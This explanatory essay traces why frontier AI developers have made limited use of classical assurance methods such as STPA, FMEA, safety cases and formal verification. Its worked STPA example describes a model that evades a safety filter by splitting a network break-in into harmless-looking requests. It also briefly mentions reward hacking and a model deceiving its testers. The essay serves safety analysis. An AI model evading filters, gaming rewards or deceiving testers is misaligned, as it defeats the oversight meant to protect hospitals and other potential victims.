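# Why classical safety-engineering assurance methods have had limited uptake in frontier AI development

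## What classical assurance methods are and what frontier developers do instead

Assurance means establishing justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear operators, railways, aircraft makers and chemical plants have done this for decades. Their methods belong to systems safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its people and organisations, and manages what could go wrong from first design to final shutdown. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly rely on other methods. They test a finished or nearly finished model for dangerous abilities, have people attack it, and publish a safety framework. This framework is the company's own policy on which abilities or risks call for which tests and protections.

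Since 2024 some of these companies have also written about safety cases, a tool from the older tradition, but they have made only limited use of them in decisions. Safety engineers and AI researchers give different reasons for this.

### Loss, hazard and risk

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with losses, which are outcomes that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, failed missions or leaked information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. The handbook separates the two because designers can control only the hazard. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind or move the nearby city, but they can help prevent the plant from releasing radioactive material. The release is the hazard, and the deaths downwind are the loss. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though flights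 sometimes end badly, because a hazard must be a state designers never want.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate. The tolerable level depends on the setting. The Wright brothers accepted a danger that no airline passenger would accept now. The fatality risk in commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, which the report equates to one person flying every day for roughly 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

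Reliability, by contrast, is the degree to which parts perform as specified. The textbook chapter *Safety* uses Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve makes the tank safer, even with thinner walls.

Accidents can also happen when every part works. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its software was supposed to cut the engines once sensors in the legs detected landing. Unfolding the legs also triggered false signals. Engineers knew this, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, and the software cut the engines 40 metres up. Leveson and Thomas ask which component failed, and there is no good answer. They ask the same about a case in which a Navy pilot followed a test plan and tried to fire a dummy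 missile at the aircraft ahead. An antenna blocked the dummy missile's path, so the software selected a live missile with a clearer path.

Systems safety developed around cases like these. For machine learning, *Safety* concludes that nobody can assure safety by analysing a model alone, because harm comes from the events that the model's outputs cause.

### STPA on a release decision

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis, a systematic procedure for finding hazards and their causes before an accident. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed the theory behind it in the early 2000s (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024, *From Silos to Systems*). Her theory attributes accidents to inadequate control, whereas older theories explained them as chains of failures. A "controller" in her theory may be a computer, a pilot or a board of directors.

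Suppose an AI company has a committee that decides whether a new model goes out to the public. Its control action is "approve release".

The analysts first name losses and hazards. For example, the loss could be harm to patients when attackers shut down a hospital's computers, and the hazard could be "The public has access to a model that will break into a hospital network on request." Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard statement because it assumes what the analysis has to establish. Negating the hazard gives the safety constraint that the public must not have access to such a model. A second constraint is that if the first fails, the company must notice and cut off access.

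The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. Executives are at the top, followed by the release committee, the engineers who run the servers, and finally the model and a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Downward arrows show orders and permissions, and upward arrows show feedback, which here means test reports and complaints of abuse. Each controller also has a "process model", its picture of the state of whatever it controls. A downward arrow means only that a channel for orders exists, and the analysts do not assume that anyone obeys. Sometimes the diagram alone exposes a flaw, such as a committee that has the power to approve but no channel for receiving bad news.

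In the third step, the analysts look for circumstances in which each control action leads to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four kinds of unsafe control action and call the list provably complete.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for "approve release" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The committee withholds approval from a repaired version while the public is using an older one whose filter is easy to get round. |
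| Given when hazardous | The committee approves a version that will break into hospital networks and whose filter does not stop it. |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The committee approves before the engineers have switched on the filter. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The committee leaves its approval in force after a way round the filter has become public knowledge. |

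The first row is easy to miss because refusing a release looks like the cautious choice. The last row applies only to actions that have a duration, so it would not cover a one-time signature on a form. It fits here if approval is a standing permission that keeps the model on the servers until the committee withdraws it. A company that treats "approve" and "withdraw" as two separate orders would instead list the same danger as a withdrawal that comes too late.

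Each entry must state the actual circumstances, whatever the committee believes about them. The committee's beliefs come in at the fourth step, when the analysts write loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe action could come about. In a scenario for the second row, testers try the filter in early March, and it stops every attempted break-in. Training continues for two weeks, and the later version learns to split the job into small requests that look harmless one at a time, which the filter lets through. The committee receives a summary that gives the March result without a version number, and approves.

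The testers measured correctly, the filter stopped what its designers meant it to stop, and the committee kept to its rule of approving only models that had passed, but the committee misunderstood the model. Under the constraint in the table, the committee must not approve a version that will carry out the break-in and get past the filter. The analysts can use the scenario to make that constraint specific enough to follow, by requiring that the committee approve only the exact version the testers examined, that the report identify that version, and that any further training cancel the result.

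They also have to consider a right decision that goes astray afterwards. The committee refuses, say, and an automatic script publishes the model anyway.

STPA is a worst-case method, so a company that completes an STPA analysis has a list of ways a loss could occur but no estimate of how likely each is. According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found everything that older techniques found in every comparison, plus many more scenarios, at lower cost. But they are describing their own method and cite presentations at their own workshops as evidence, so the claim should be treated with some caution.

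### FMEA and its risk number

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is older and works in the opposite direction, from the bottom up. IEEE's explainer *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* traces it to the US military of the 1940s. Analysts list how each part of a system or step of a process could fail and trace the effects upwards. They then give each failure three ratings, usually from 1 to 10: severity, occurrence and detection. Counterintuitively, a higher detection rating means that a failure is harder to catch. In O'Reilly's *FMEA Severity, Occurrence, Detection Tables*, a failure that the team always catches gets a 1, and one that it never catches gets a 10.

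Multiplying the ratings gives the risk priority number. If the company's filter misses requests in a language that its designers overlooked, the line might read:

severity 9 × occurrence 4 × detection 7 = 252, out of a possible 1,000.

The team fixes the failures with the highest scores first. A well-known weakness of this scoring is that all three ratings count equally. A lethal failure that is rare and easy to catch may score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a minor nuisance scores 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 and is fixed first. An FMEA handbook for the car industry has since introduced a ranking that gives severity the most weight.

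FMEA works well for questions such as "what happens if this part breaks?" It is much weaker on the Mars lander, where nothing broke, and on the March test report, unless an analyst thought to list "the summary lacks a version number" as a failure. Engineers often pair FMEA with fault tree analysis, in which they start from a hazard and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it.

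### Safety cases

A hazard analysis lists dangers and the measures against them. A safety case is the written argument, with supporting evidence, that those measures are good enough. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a clear trail "from safety claims through arguments to evidence" (*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022).

For the release committee, the claim might be that six months of public access to this version carries a tolerable risk of hospital break-ins. The evidence might be a thousand failed attempts by hired attackers. The argument is everything that must be true for the evidence to support the claim: the hired attackers were as skilled as the real ones will be, they had the same version and tools, and six months is short enough for their findings to stay current. Writers of safety cases tend to skip the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*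 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on test evidence with no argument in between.

Safety cases come from British nuclear licensing. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the requirement to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, which created a licensing scheme in response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England. Feakins and colleagues date the formal start to 1965, when the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the earlier law. The 1965 Act requires a nuclear plant to have a licence before it operates, and a standard licence condition requires the licence holder to produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). Other British industries followed, often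 after disasters. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases only after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 men.

The operator writes the safety case, because it creates the risk and knows the plant. An independent regulator then challenges the case and can forbid the operation. In Britain, the operator has to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning it must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Wilkinson, a safety official, thought most of the benefit came from writing the case. For example, one oil company discovered while preparing its case that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework on a platform had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million to fix this.

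The timing of a safety case matters as much as its structure. ONR's inspectors expect a case for every stage in a plant's life, from design through construction and operation to decommissioning. An early case mostly states intentions and principles, with the full evidence to follow, but an adequate case must exist before each stage begins. Under ONR's *Safety cases*, a later guide for the same inspectors, the operator addresses how it will control hazards before the risks from them exist. For a power station, this means establishing before construction starts that the layout allows safe operation, when moving a wall requires only a new drawing.

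Sujan and colleagues reviewed six British industries and found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. The industries had adopted safety cases because stating one's reasoning explicitly seemed obviously better than leaving it unstated. Aircraft certification, which has one of the best safety records anywhere, does not require them. Some safety cases have also been poor. An official review of the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, severely criticised both how its safety case was written and how others had assessed it. Engineers use the term "paper safety" when a safety case only confirms what its owner had already decided.

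Every safety case is also tied to a stated use and setting. Its argument applies only within the system's operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work.

### Formal verification

A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough to check the system against. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs tried, a proof covers every input within its assumptions. Formal verification is possible for ordinary software but takes substantial effort. Researchers have proof methods for neural networks too, mainly for narrow properties. A typical one is robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for a particular input and every other input within a small distance of it. Such a proof might establish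 that the network still classifies a slightly blurred stop sign as a stop sign.

A proof cannot establish that the specification was right. Even if engineers had correctly proved that the lander's software met its requirements, the spacecraft would still have been lost, because the requirements omitted the false leg signals. *Safety* adds that trained models have no meaningful functional specification, a difficulty particular to machine learning.

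### The usual practice of frontier developers

At a frontier developer today, the release committee would usually base its decision on other material. Much of it later appears in a system card, a document the company publishes with a model to describe it and report test results.

Frontier developers rely mainly on capability evaluations, in which engineers give the model tasks that stand in for a danger, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a practice network, and score how far it gets. The committee learns what this version managed with the testers' tools and instructions, but not how far a more patient or inventive user could take the same model, or what dangers it poses that nobody wrote a test for. The first step of STPA is largely meant to find these untested dangers.

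In red-teaming, which is less scripted, people or other AI models try to make the model misbehave. Rismani and colleagues group it with FMEA as a way of anticipating how a model will behave in adversarial or unexpected conditions, and note that such tools are usually applied to the model by itself. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence that the model is safe. If a thousand independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which would allow some 3,000 successes in a million similar attempts by the public. Even this figure assumes that the public attacks in the same way as the red team did.

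Thresholds connect the tests to decisions. A company writes down in advance which protections must be in place before release if a model can do a certain thing. The committee then doesn't have to invent a standard while a finished model is waiting and colleagues want to ship it. But a capability threshold marks only an ability, which is one part of risk as engineers define it. The same skill at breaking into networks poses more risk when anyone can use it than when only twenty vetted researchers can. The company still needs a separate argument about whether the risk that remains after the protections is tolerable.

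These safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts for signs of abuse, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft. Testing each safeguard shows whether it stops the attacks the testers tried, but is a poorer guide to how the safeguards perform together. Suppose refusal training and the filter each miss one harmful request in a hundred. If their misses are independent, one harmful request in 10,000 gets past both, but if the same trick defeats both, one in a hundred does. Leveson and Thomas list this kind of independence among the assumptions behind the older, part-by-part methods, and they think it seldom holds in complex software.

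The last practice is staged release. The company lets its own staff use the model, then a small outside group, then everyone, and watches for problems at each stage. This is the only practice in the list that yields evidence from real use. However, a small group of invited users may not include anyone with bad intentions, and if the company publishes the model's weights, it cannot recall them.

Developers could build a safety case from this material, and researchers have drafted several. Feakins and colleagues, who write from the perspective of safety assurance, object that these drafts start too late. Most of the drafts argue that tests of an existing model have not found dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is fit to fly because of design decisions its makers took over years, and that trials such as firing birds into it are one step among many. They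 think the case for a model should also cover its training data, its makers' choice of methods, and whether they should have built that kind of system at all. Clymer and colleagues, whose framework much of the later work builds on, deliberately focused on deployment decisions and noted that the same approach could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training.

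## How safety engineers and AI safety researchers came into contact

The first safety case drafts for frontier models date from 2024, but safety engineers and AI researchers had been reading each other's work on and off since at least 2016. Two papers from that year address what safety means for machine learning, but they have very little in common.

### Two papers from 2016

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (January 2016), Varshney, who worked at IBM, applied a general engineering definition of safety to machine learning. He counts a bad outcome as a harm only if its severity passes some threshold. Under this definition, designers make a system safer by reducing both the risk of harm, where they know the probabilities, and the uncertainty about harm, where they don't.

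Standard machine learning deals only with the risk. Engineers want a model h with a low expected loss:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Here X is the input, Y is the right answer, and L is a penalty for the gap between the model's prediction and that answer. Since the engineers don't know the true distribution of cases, they minimise the average loss over m training examples instead:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

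With enough examples, the average approaches the true risk. Varshney lists several reasons why this is not enough for safety. The training examples may come from a different population from the one the model will meet. Even in the right population, rare combinations of features may never turn up in training, so the model's answers for them depend on assumptions built into the method. Good average performance does not ensure good results if a hospital will use the model on only a handful of patients. L also usually measures prediction error rather than injury.

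He thought these problems mattered for applications such as medical diagnosis, loans and prison sentences, but much less for choosing the top story on a news site, where mistakes do little harm and data is plentiful. For the serious applications, he adopted four strategies from engineering.

| Strategy | Engineering example | Machine learning counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keep hydrogen out of an airship | Use models that people can interpret, and leave out features that don't cause the outcome |
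| Safety reserves | Design for less than the load that would break the structure | Limit the worst case over everything the designers don't know |
| Safe fail | Fit a fuse, or a dead man's switch on a train | Let the model decline to answer and pass the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Interfaces that warn users about mistakes, and open code and data that outsiders can audit |

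To express the safety reserve mathematically, let θ stand for what the designers don't know, such as how far the hospital's patients differ from the training data. The designers choose the model h that minimises the largest value of R(h, θ) − R*(θ), where R(h, θ) is the risk of h and R*(θ) is the risk of the best model they could have built if they had known θ.

Varshney's division of applications assumes that developers know what their model is for. That was reasonable in 2016, but a general-purpose model may suggest a headline in one conversation and discuss chest pain in the next. His four strategies are also design principles and, unlike STPA and FMEA, don't include a procedure for finding hazards.

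In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda that AI safety researchers still use. The six worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic. The paper defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design of AI systems, and sorts their causes by where in the design process something went wrong.

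"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it is slower ("negative side effects"), or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one ("reward hacking"). It can't ask the owner about every object before throwing it out ("scalable oversight"). While learning, it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet ("safe exploration"), and habits that worked in an office might be dangerous in a factory ("distributional shift").

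The paper has 170 references. Those closest to safety engineering cover formal verification of aircraft collision avoidance and traffic control, and control-theory methods for keeping a system within reach of a safe state. None is about hazard analysis or safety cases, and none is by Leveson or Varshney. Amodei and colleagues praise the verification work in a short paragraph, but note that it hasn't focused much on modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible".

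The paper was right about verification, but an analyst can draw a control diagram or write a safety argument without proving anything about a neural network. Someone who learned about AI safety from this paper would have encountered safety engineering mainly as formal verification, and would have had little reason to look further.

### Joint workshops, 2018 to 2020

Safety engineers did read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In 2018, Rob Alexander, who taught high-integrity systems engineering at the University of York, invited a systems-safety mailing list to the first International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE). The workshop was held that September in Västerås, Sweden, alongside SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. *Call for Papers* (Alexander, 2018) includes all five of the concrete problems, mixed in with certification, runtime monitoring and liability.

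The steering committee brought together people who might not otherwise have met. Stuart Russell and Mark Nitzberg came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research group at Berkeley, and Philip Koopman was an engineer at Carnegie Mellon known for his work on self-driving car safety. Neither this committee nor the organising committee included anyone from a frontier developer.

Many of the workshop papers listed in Researchr's *safecomp 2018w* (2018) concern automated driving, and another concerns unmanned aircraft. One title is a question about whether we could issue driving licences to autonomous vehicles. These are natural subjects for safety engineers, because a car has a stated use and its makers can describe the roads and weather it should handle. OpenAI and DeepMind were building quite different systems.

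A second series, SafeAI, brought the engineers to the AI researchers by meeting at AAAI, one of the main AI conferences. The January 2019 meeting in Honolulu, co-organised by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had 22 papers, according to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019). CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) lists researchers from Cambridge and Liverpool among its editors, along with an engineer from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft and weapons manufacturer. The sessions included one on automated driving and another on "New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety".

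This time the speakers included someone from a frontier developer. Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain gave an invited talk on adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. But that is a machine learning topic, and so was the subject of the best paper, an IBM method for detecting backdoors in neural networks. The speaker closest to assurance was Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the US military's research agency, who talked about its Assured Autonomy programme.

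A related workshop met in Macao that August. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019) lists an invited talk by John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli on a framework for assuring the safety of autonomous systems. McDermid and Habli are safety engineers at York, and Habli also co-wrote the two safety case papers by Sujan and by Feakins. In a paper for the same workshop, DeepMind researchers used causal diagrams to compare proposals for making advanced AI safe.

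By February 2020 the organisers came from both fields. *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) lists McDermid alongside Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The programme for that SafeAI meeting, held in New York, includes a session on assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases, with Mallah as discussant. One paper examined how a machine learning component can contribute to a hazard. Another, co-authored by Habli, offered reusable patterns for arguing that such a component is safe enough.

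So safety engineers were explaining this method to people in AI safety four years before the papers usually credited with introducing it. Little seems to have come of it at the time. The organisers were still trying to agree on what the field covered, through an "AI Safety Landscape" project. SafeAI (2020) lists related initiatives, including York's body of knowledge on assuring autonomy and DeepMind's division of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance.

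Safety engineers organised these four workshops with academics and non-profits, and nobody from OpenAI or DeepMind is on the organisers' lists. The lists don't show who attended, but a few people from the companies clearly took part.

### An alignment researcher reads Leveson

Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, recommended Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World* to Rohin Shah, who wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment research. Shah enjoyed the book and sent his readers a long summary of it in 2020.

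Much of what he passed on was about organisations. Safety costs less if a company designs it in from the start. Junior staff need a way to report problems to the top of the company. A company also needs a dedicated safety team, because when safety is everyone's job, no one takes responsibility for it. Putting that team inside quality assurance is a mistake, since people there check things after the fact. As years pass without an accident, systems drift towards higher risk unless people make a deliberate effort to prevent it.

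He was also struck by the way investigators blame operators. In his favourite example, an accident report gives no clear reason why staff took 31 minutes to respond to a gas alarm. Leveson points out that the reason is in the same passage, which mentions that earlier alarms had turned out to be minor releases.

Shah doubted that any of this would help much with the technical problem he worked on, building an AI system that tries to do what its operator wants. Leveson's theory describes systems with several levels, where each level constrains the one below. A neural network looks more like a single object. It has some internal levels, such as edge detectors that feed dog detectors, but researchers had no language for describing those levels in advanced systems and no way to control them. He expected the theory to be more useful for AI governance. A society might impose a constraint such as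 "AI systems should report potentially impactful new technologies to such-and-such committee", and an AI that tries to do what its operator wants would be a good building block for enforcing it.

Leveson could fairly answer that Shah should have drawn the system boundary to include the engineers, monitors and release committee that oversee a network in use, since STPA applies to that whole arrangement. Analysts can use STPA to establish that the committee must never approve a model that deceives its testers, and to trace how such an approval might happen. But this leaves Shah's question unanswered, because STPA doesn't provide a way to train a model that doesn't deceive them.

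The vocabulary of systems safety was spreading anyway. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems*, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini. It names three "sources of hazards" (starting safety research too late, the unfamiliar complexity of machine learning systems, and competitive pressure) and argues for building safety into a system early in its design. An online course in machine learning safety later recommended Leveson's book.

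### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

Achiam also took part in an attempt to apply a classical method to Codex, an OpenAI language model trained to write computer code. It was probably the fullest such attempt inside a frontier developer in those years. The paper's lead author, Heidy Khlaaf, had worked at Adelard, a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical software, including software for nuclear plants.

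Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) published a short version of the hazard analysis alongside the model, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their section on hazards cites Leveson, and they hoped to encourage a norm of detailed impact analysis in major machine learning projects. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) set out the full method step by step in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*.

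The team first tested what Codex could do, and acknowledged that this might look backwards. Analysts normally know roughly what a system can do and how it fails before they assess its risks, but nobody knew this about Codex. The team took properties that computer scientists use to describe how demanding a formal specification is, and used them to test how demanding a plain-English request Codex could handle. Codex could handle two or three interacting variables but struggled with four. It could fill in a single function or module but not design a program spread over several. It never wrote correct code for tasks that required processes to run at the same time and coordinate.

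With that baseline, the team looked for hazards from six sources:

- the applications people might build
- alignment, meaning whether the model's behaviour matches the user's intentions
- the design of the product around the model
- legal and regulatory oversight
- defence and security
- economic and environmental effects

They also defined four kinds of loss, because they thought the standard definitions left out much of the harm a language model could do. "Direct harm" covers physical and psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, violations of rights and the erosion of democratic structures. "Incitement, manipulation, or radicalization" means that the model's output leads someone to hurt themselves or others. "Discriminatory harm" means contributing to systemic harm against a group. "Causing consequential error" means leading people or institutions into mistakes that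 make lives worse, which excludes trivial errors such as a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating.

The team then rated each hazard's severity from 1 to 4 and its probability from A to E. The probability scale came from a US military standard for system safety, but the team rewrote the severity categories to fit the new losses. The two ratings form a "hazard risk index", which determines who has to act.

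| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Upper management decides | Management review |
| 2 Critical | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Management review |
| 3 Major | Stop and fix | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Management review | Management review |
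| 4 Minor | Management review | Management review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The paper works through three simplified examples. In one, a programmer gives Codex code that contains a bug, and Codex continues in the same style and adds more bugs. In another, Codex writes code that encodes bias, such as by assuming there are only two genders. Both are initially rated 2B, which requires stopping operations and fixing the problem immediately. Controls such as filters, security tools and documentation lower both to 2C, which still requires a decision by upper management.

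In the third example, a hostile group uses Codex to help build an aerospace or weapons system. The team rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could manage only narrow tasks. The rating holds only while the model stays weak, so they called for continuous testing of its capabilities. With limits on how much a user could request, the rating falls to 3E, a lower severity at the same probability. This is strange, because a limit on use should make the weapon less likely, and it is hard to see why it would make a finished weapon less deadly.

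Khlaaf and colleagues suggest choosing among controls using the British test from the previous section, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Their immediate options include rate limits, filters, monitoring for unusual use, and interfaces designed to keep programmers from "falling asleep at the wheel" and accepting bad code. Their longer-term ideas include changing the model's architecture so that security tools can analyse its output more easily. They acknowledge that they had little quantitative data and did not yet know how each control would affect the index.

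This analysis is closer to the military standard than to STPA. It has no diagram of who controls what, and it doesn't cover OpenAI's own release process. It does rate an alignment failure on the same scale as biased code and help with building weapons.

Unlike Codex's hazard analysis, OpenAI's later Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, ties safeguards to levels of capability and has no hazard risk index. Testing capabilities first became standard practice at frontier developers, but that idea also had other sources, so Codex's hazard analysis may not have been the model for it.

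### Objections from systems safety

Some researchers outside the companies thought the AI safety field had defined its subject too narrowly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper that had circulated since 2020, compared three of the five concrete problems with real cases.

Under safe exploration they discuss the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. News reports focused on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had a system for reviewing drivers' behaviour afterwards, but managers rarely used it, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, the driver could have overridden the autopilot at any time. Investigators found that he relied on it too heavily and that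 the car's way of checking his attention didn't work.

Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser that a Texas hospital built with IBM's Watson for $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a breakthrough drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

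A few selected cases can't show how common such causes are, and a research agenda for future systems doesn't have to account for a 2016 car crash. Still, Amodei and colleagues had attributed accidents to design and training, and a better reward function would not have made Uber's managers check on their drivers.

Roel Dobbe, a control engineer by training who had moved to Delft University of Technology, developed the argument in a handbook chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Dobbe draws seven lessons from Leveson and finds that neither the literature on AI systems nor the policy proposals of the time had incorporated them.

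Dobbe's most telling example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly with the help of a risk classification system. He checks the case against Leveson's four conditions for any controller: it needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and an adequate model of what it controls. The Dutch system could act, but it used illegitimate inputs and its goals included no safeguards. It also had no model of how a false accusation affects a family, and an analyst who had included the families in the model would have seen the hazard.

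AI developers' own researchers gave safety engineering a smaller role. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a study led by Google DeepMind, says that parts of software safety engineering apply to AI but should not be relied on alone. It explains AI safety using the 2016 example of a cleaning robot and the later agenda by Hendrycks and his co-authors.

The disagreement became public in February 2025, a week after 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey for governments of the risks of general-purpose AI. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) objects that the experts define the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs, which he regards as a matter of reliability. A facial recognition system that never makes a mistake can still help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet aviation uses them safely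 because pilots get updates and train for surprises.

Dobbe welcomed the experts' discussion of system safety approaches but regretted that it didn't appear in the executive summary. His own conclusion went much further than theirs. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because safety depends on the context of use, and for many safety-critical settings he would choose simpler, purpose-built systems. That advice is useful to a hospital, but less so to a developer that will release a general-purpose model anyway and must decide which safeguards to put on it.

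### Safety cases reach AI safety researchers

Safety cases offered the developer something more practical. In March 2024 Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. They ask a developer to define the whole system and its setting, name the outcomes it must prevent, and then assess the risk from each part and from the parts together. They also sort the possible arguments into four types, which the hospital example can illustrate:

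- **Inability:** the model can't break into a hospital network.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but filters and monitoring would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could get past them, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned trust judge the model to be safe.

The last two would make little sense for a nuclear reactor, which has no intentions. This may be why the paper appealed to alignment researchers where earlier imports had not. Shah had found no place in Leveson's theory for his question about what an AI system is trying to do, but the paper's argument includes that question as a step.

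In October 2024, Marie Buhl and colleagues published *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, which argues for safety cases to a policy audience. The paper describes how companies could use them to regulate themselves and how governments could require them, and discusses what would have to happen before decision-makers could rely on them heavily.

The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had already announced work on safety cases in August 2024. Its staff then wrote templates and sketches with outside researchers, beginning with an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. A government body was now putting staff time into a classical method, which none of the workshops had achieved, but the researchers' sketches are still some way from a document used to decide whether a company may release a model. Safety engineers at York have since criticised which parts of the method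 AI researchers borrowed and which they left out.

### Who the developers and institutes hired

If developers had seriously adopted these methods, they would presumably have hired people who knew how to use them. The evidence about such hiring is very thin and comes mostly from individual careers.

Khlaaf is the clearest example of a safety engineer at a frontier developer. She had left OpenAI by the time the Codex framework came out, and two of her co-authors, Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, left in 2024. The best-known technical appointments at government institutes went to alignment researchers. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British institute, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, became head of AI safety at the American one in 2024.

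These people are prominent, which makes them a poor sample of the workforce. A former railway or aviation engineer in a middle-ranking job could easily go unnoticed, and developers don't publish figures on what their safety staff did before. Job advertisements from 2025 and 2026 could in principle show whether demand for such engineers has grown, but without a systematic count they don't support a conclusion either way. Even a good count would measure only what employers asked for, and "safety" experience may mean hazard analysis, red-teaming or content moderation.

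## What frontier developers' own documents have adopted

A developer's published documents are better evidence of adoption than its employees' careers, because the company uses them to commit to particular steps before particular decisions. The relevant documents are safety frameworks, system cards, and the risk reports in which some developers argue that the remaining danger from their models is acceptable. Five things in these documents would suggest the influence of classical safety engineering: a named hazard analysis method, safety cases, numerical risk targets, formal verification, and review by someone independent of the company.

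By late 2026, frontier developers had adopted safety cases more than the other assurance methods. Google DeepMind has required them before some releases since 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI began to call for them before its most advanced training runs. Outsiders test many models, but usually at the developer's invitation. The other three methods hardly appear in developers' documents.

### Hazard analysis without a named method

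*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, describes FMEA and STPA but says it is unclear whether anyone has used them in practice. Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that no frontier developer described in detail a structured way of finding and analysing hazards. OpenAI's work on Codex is a partial exception to both findings, though it used neither FMEA nor STPA.

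OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of what developers write instead. OpenAI starts from a model's abilities, and tracks an ability closely if it meets five conditions:

- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can build or borrow tests that measure it.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
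- The harm is "net new", so nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

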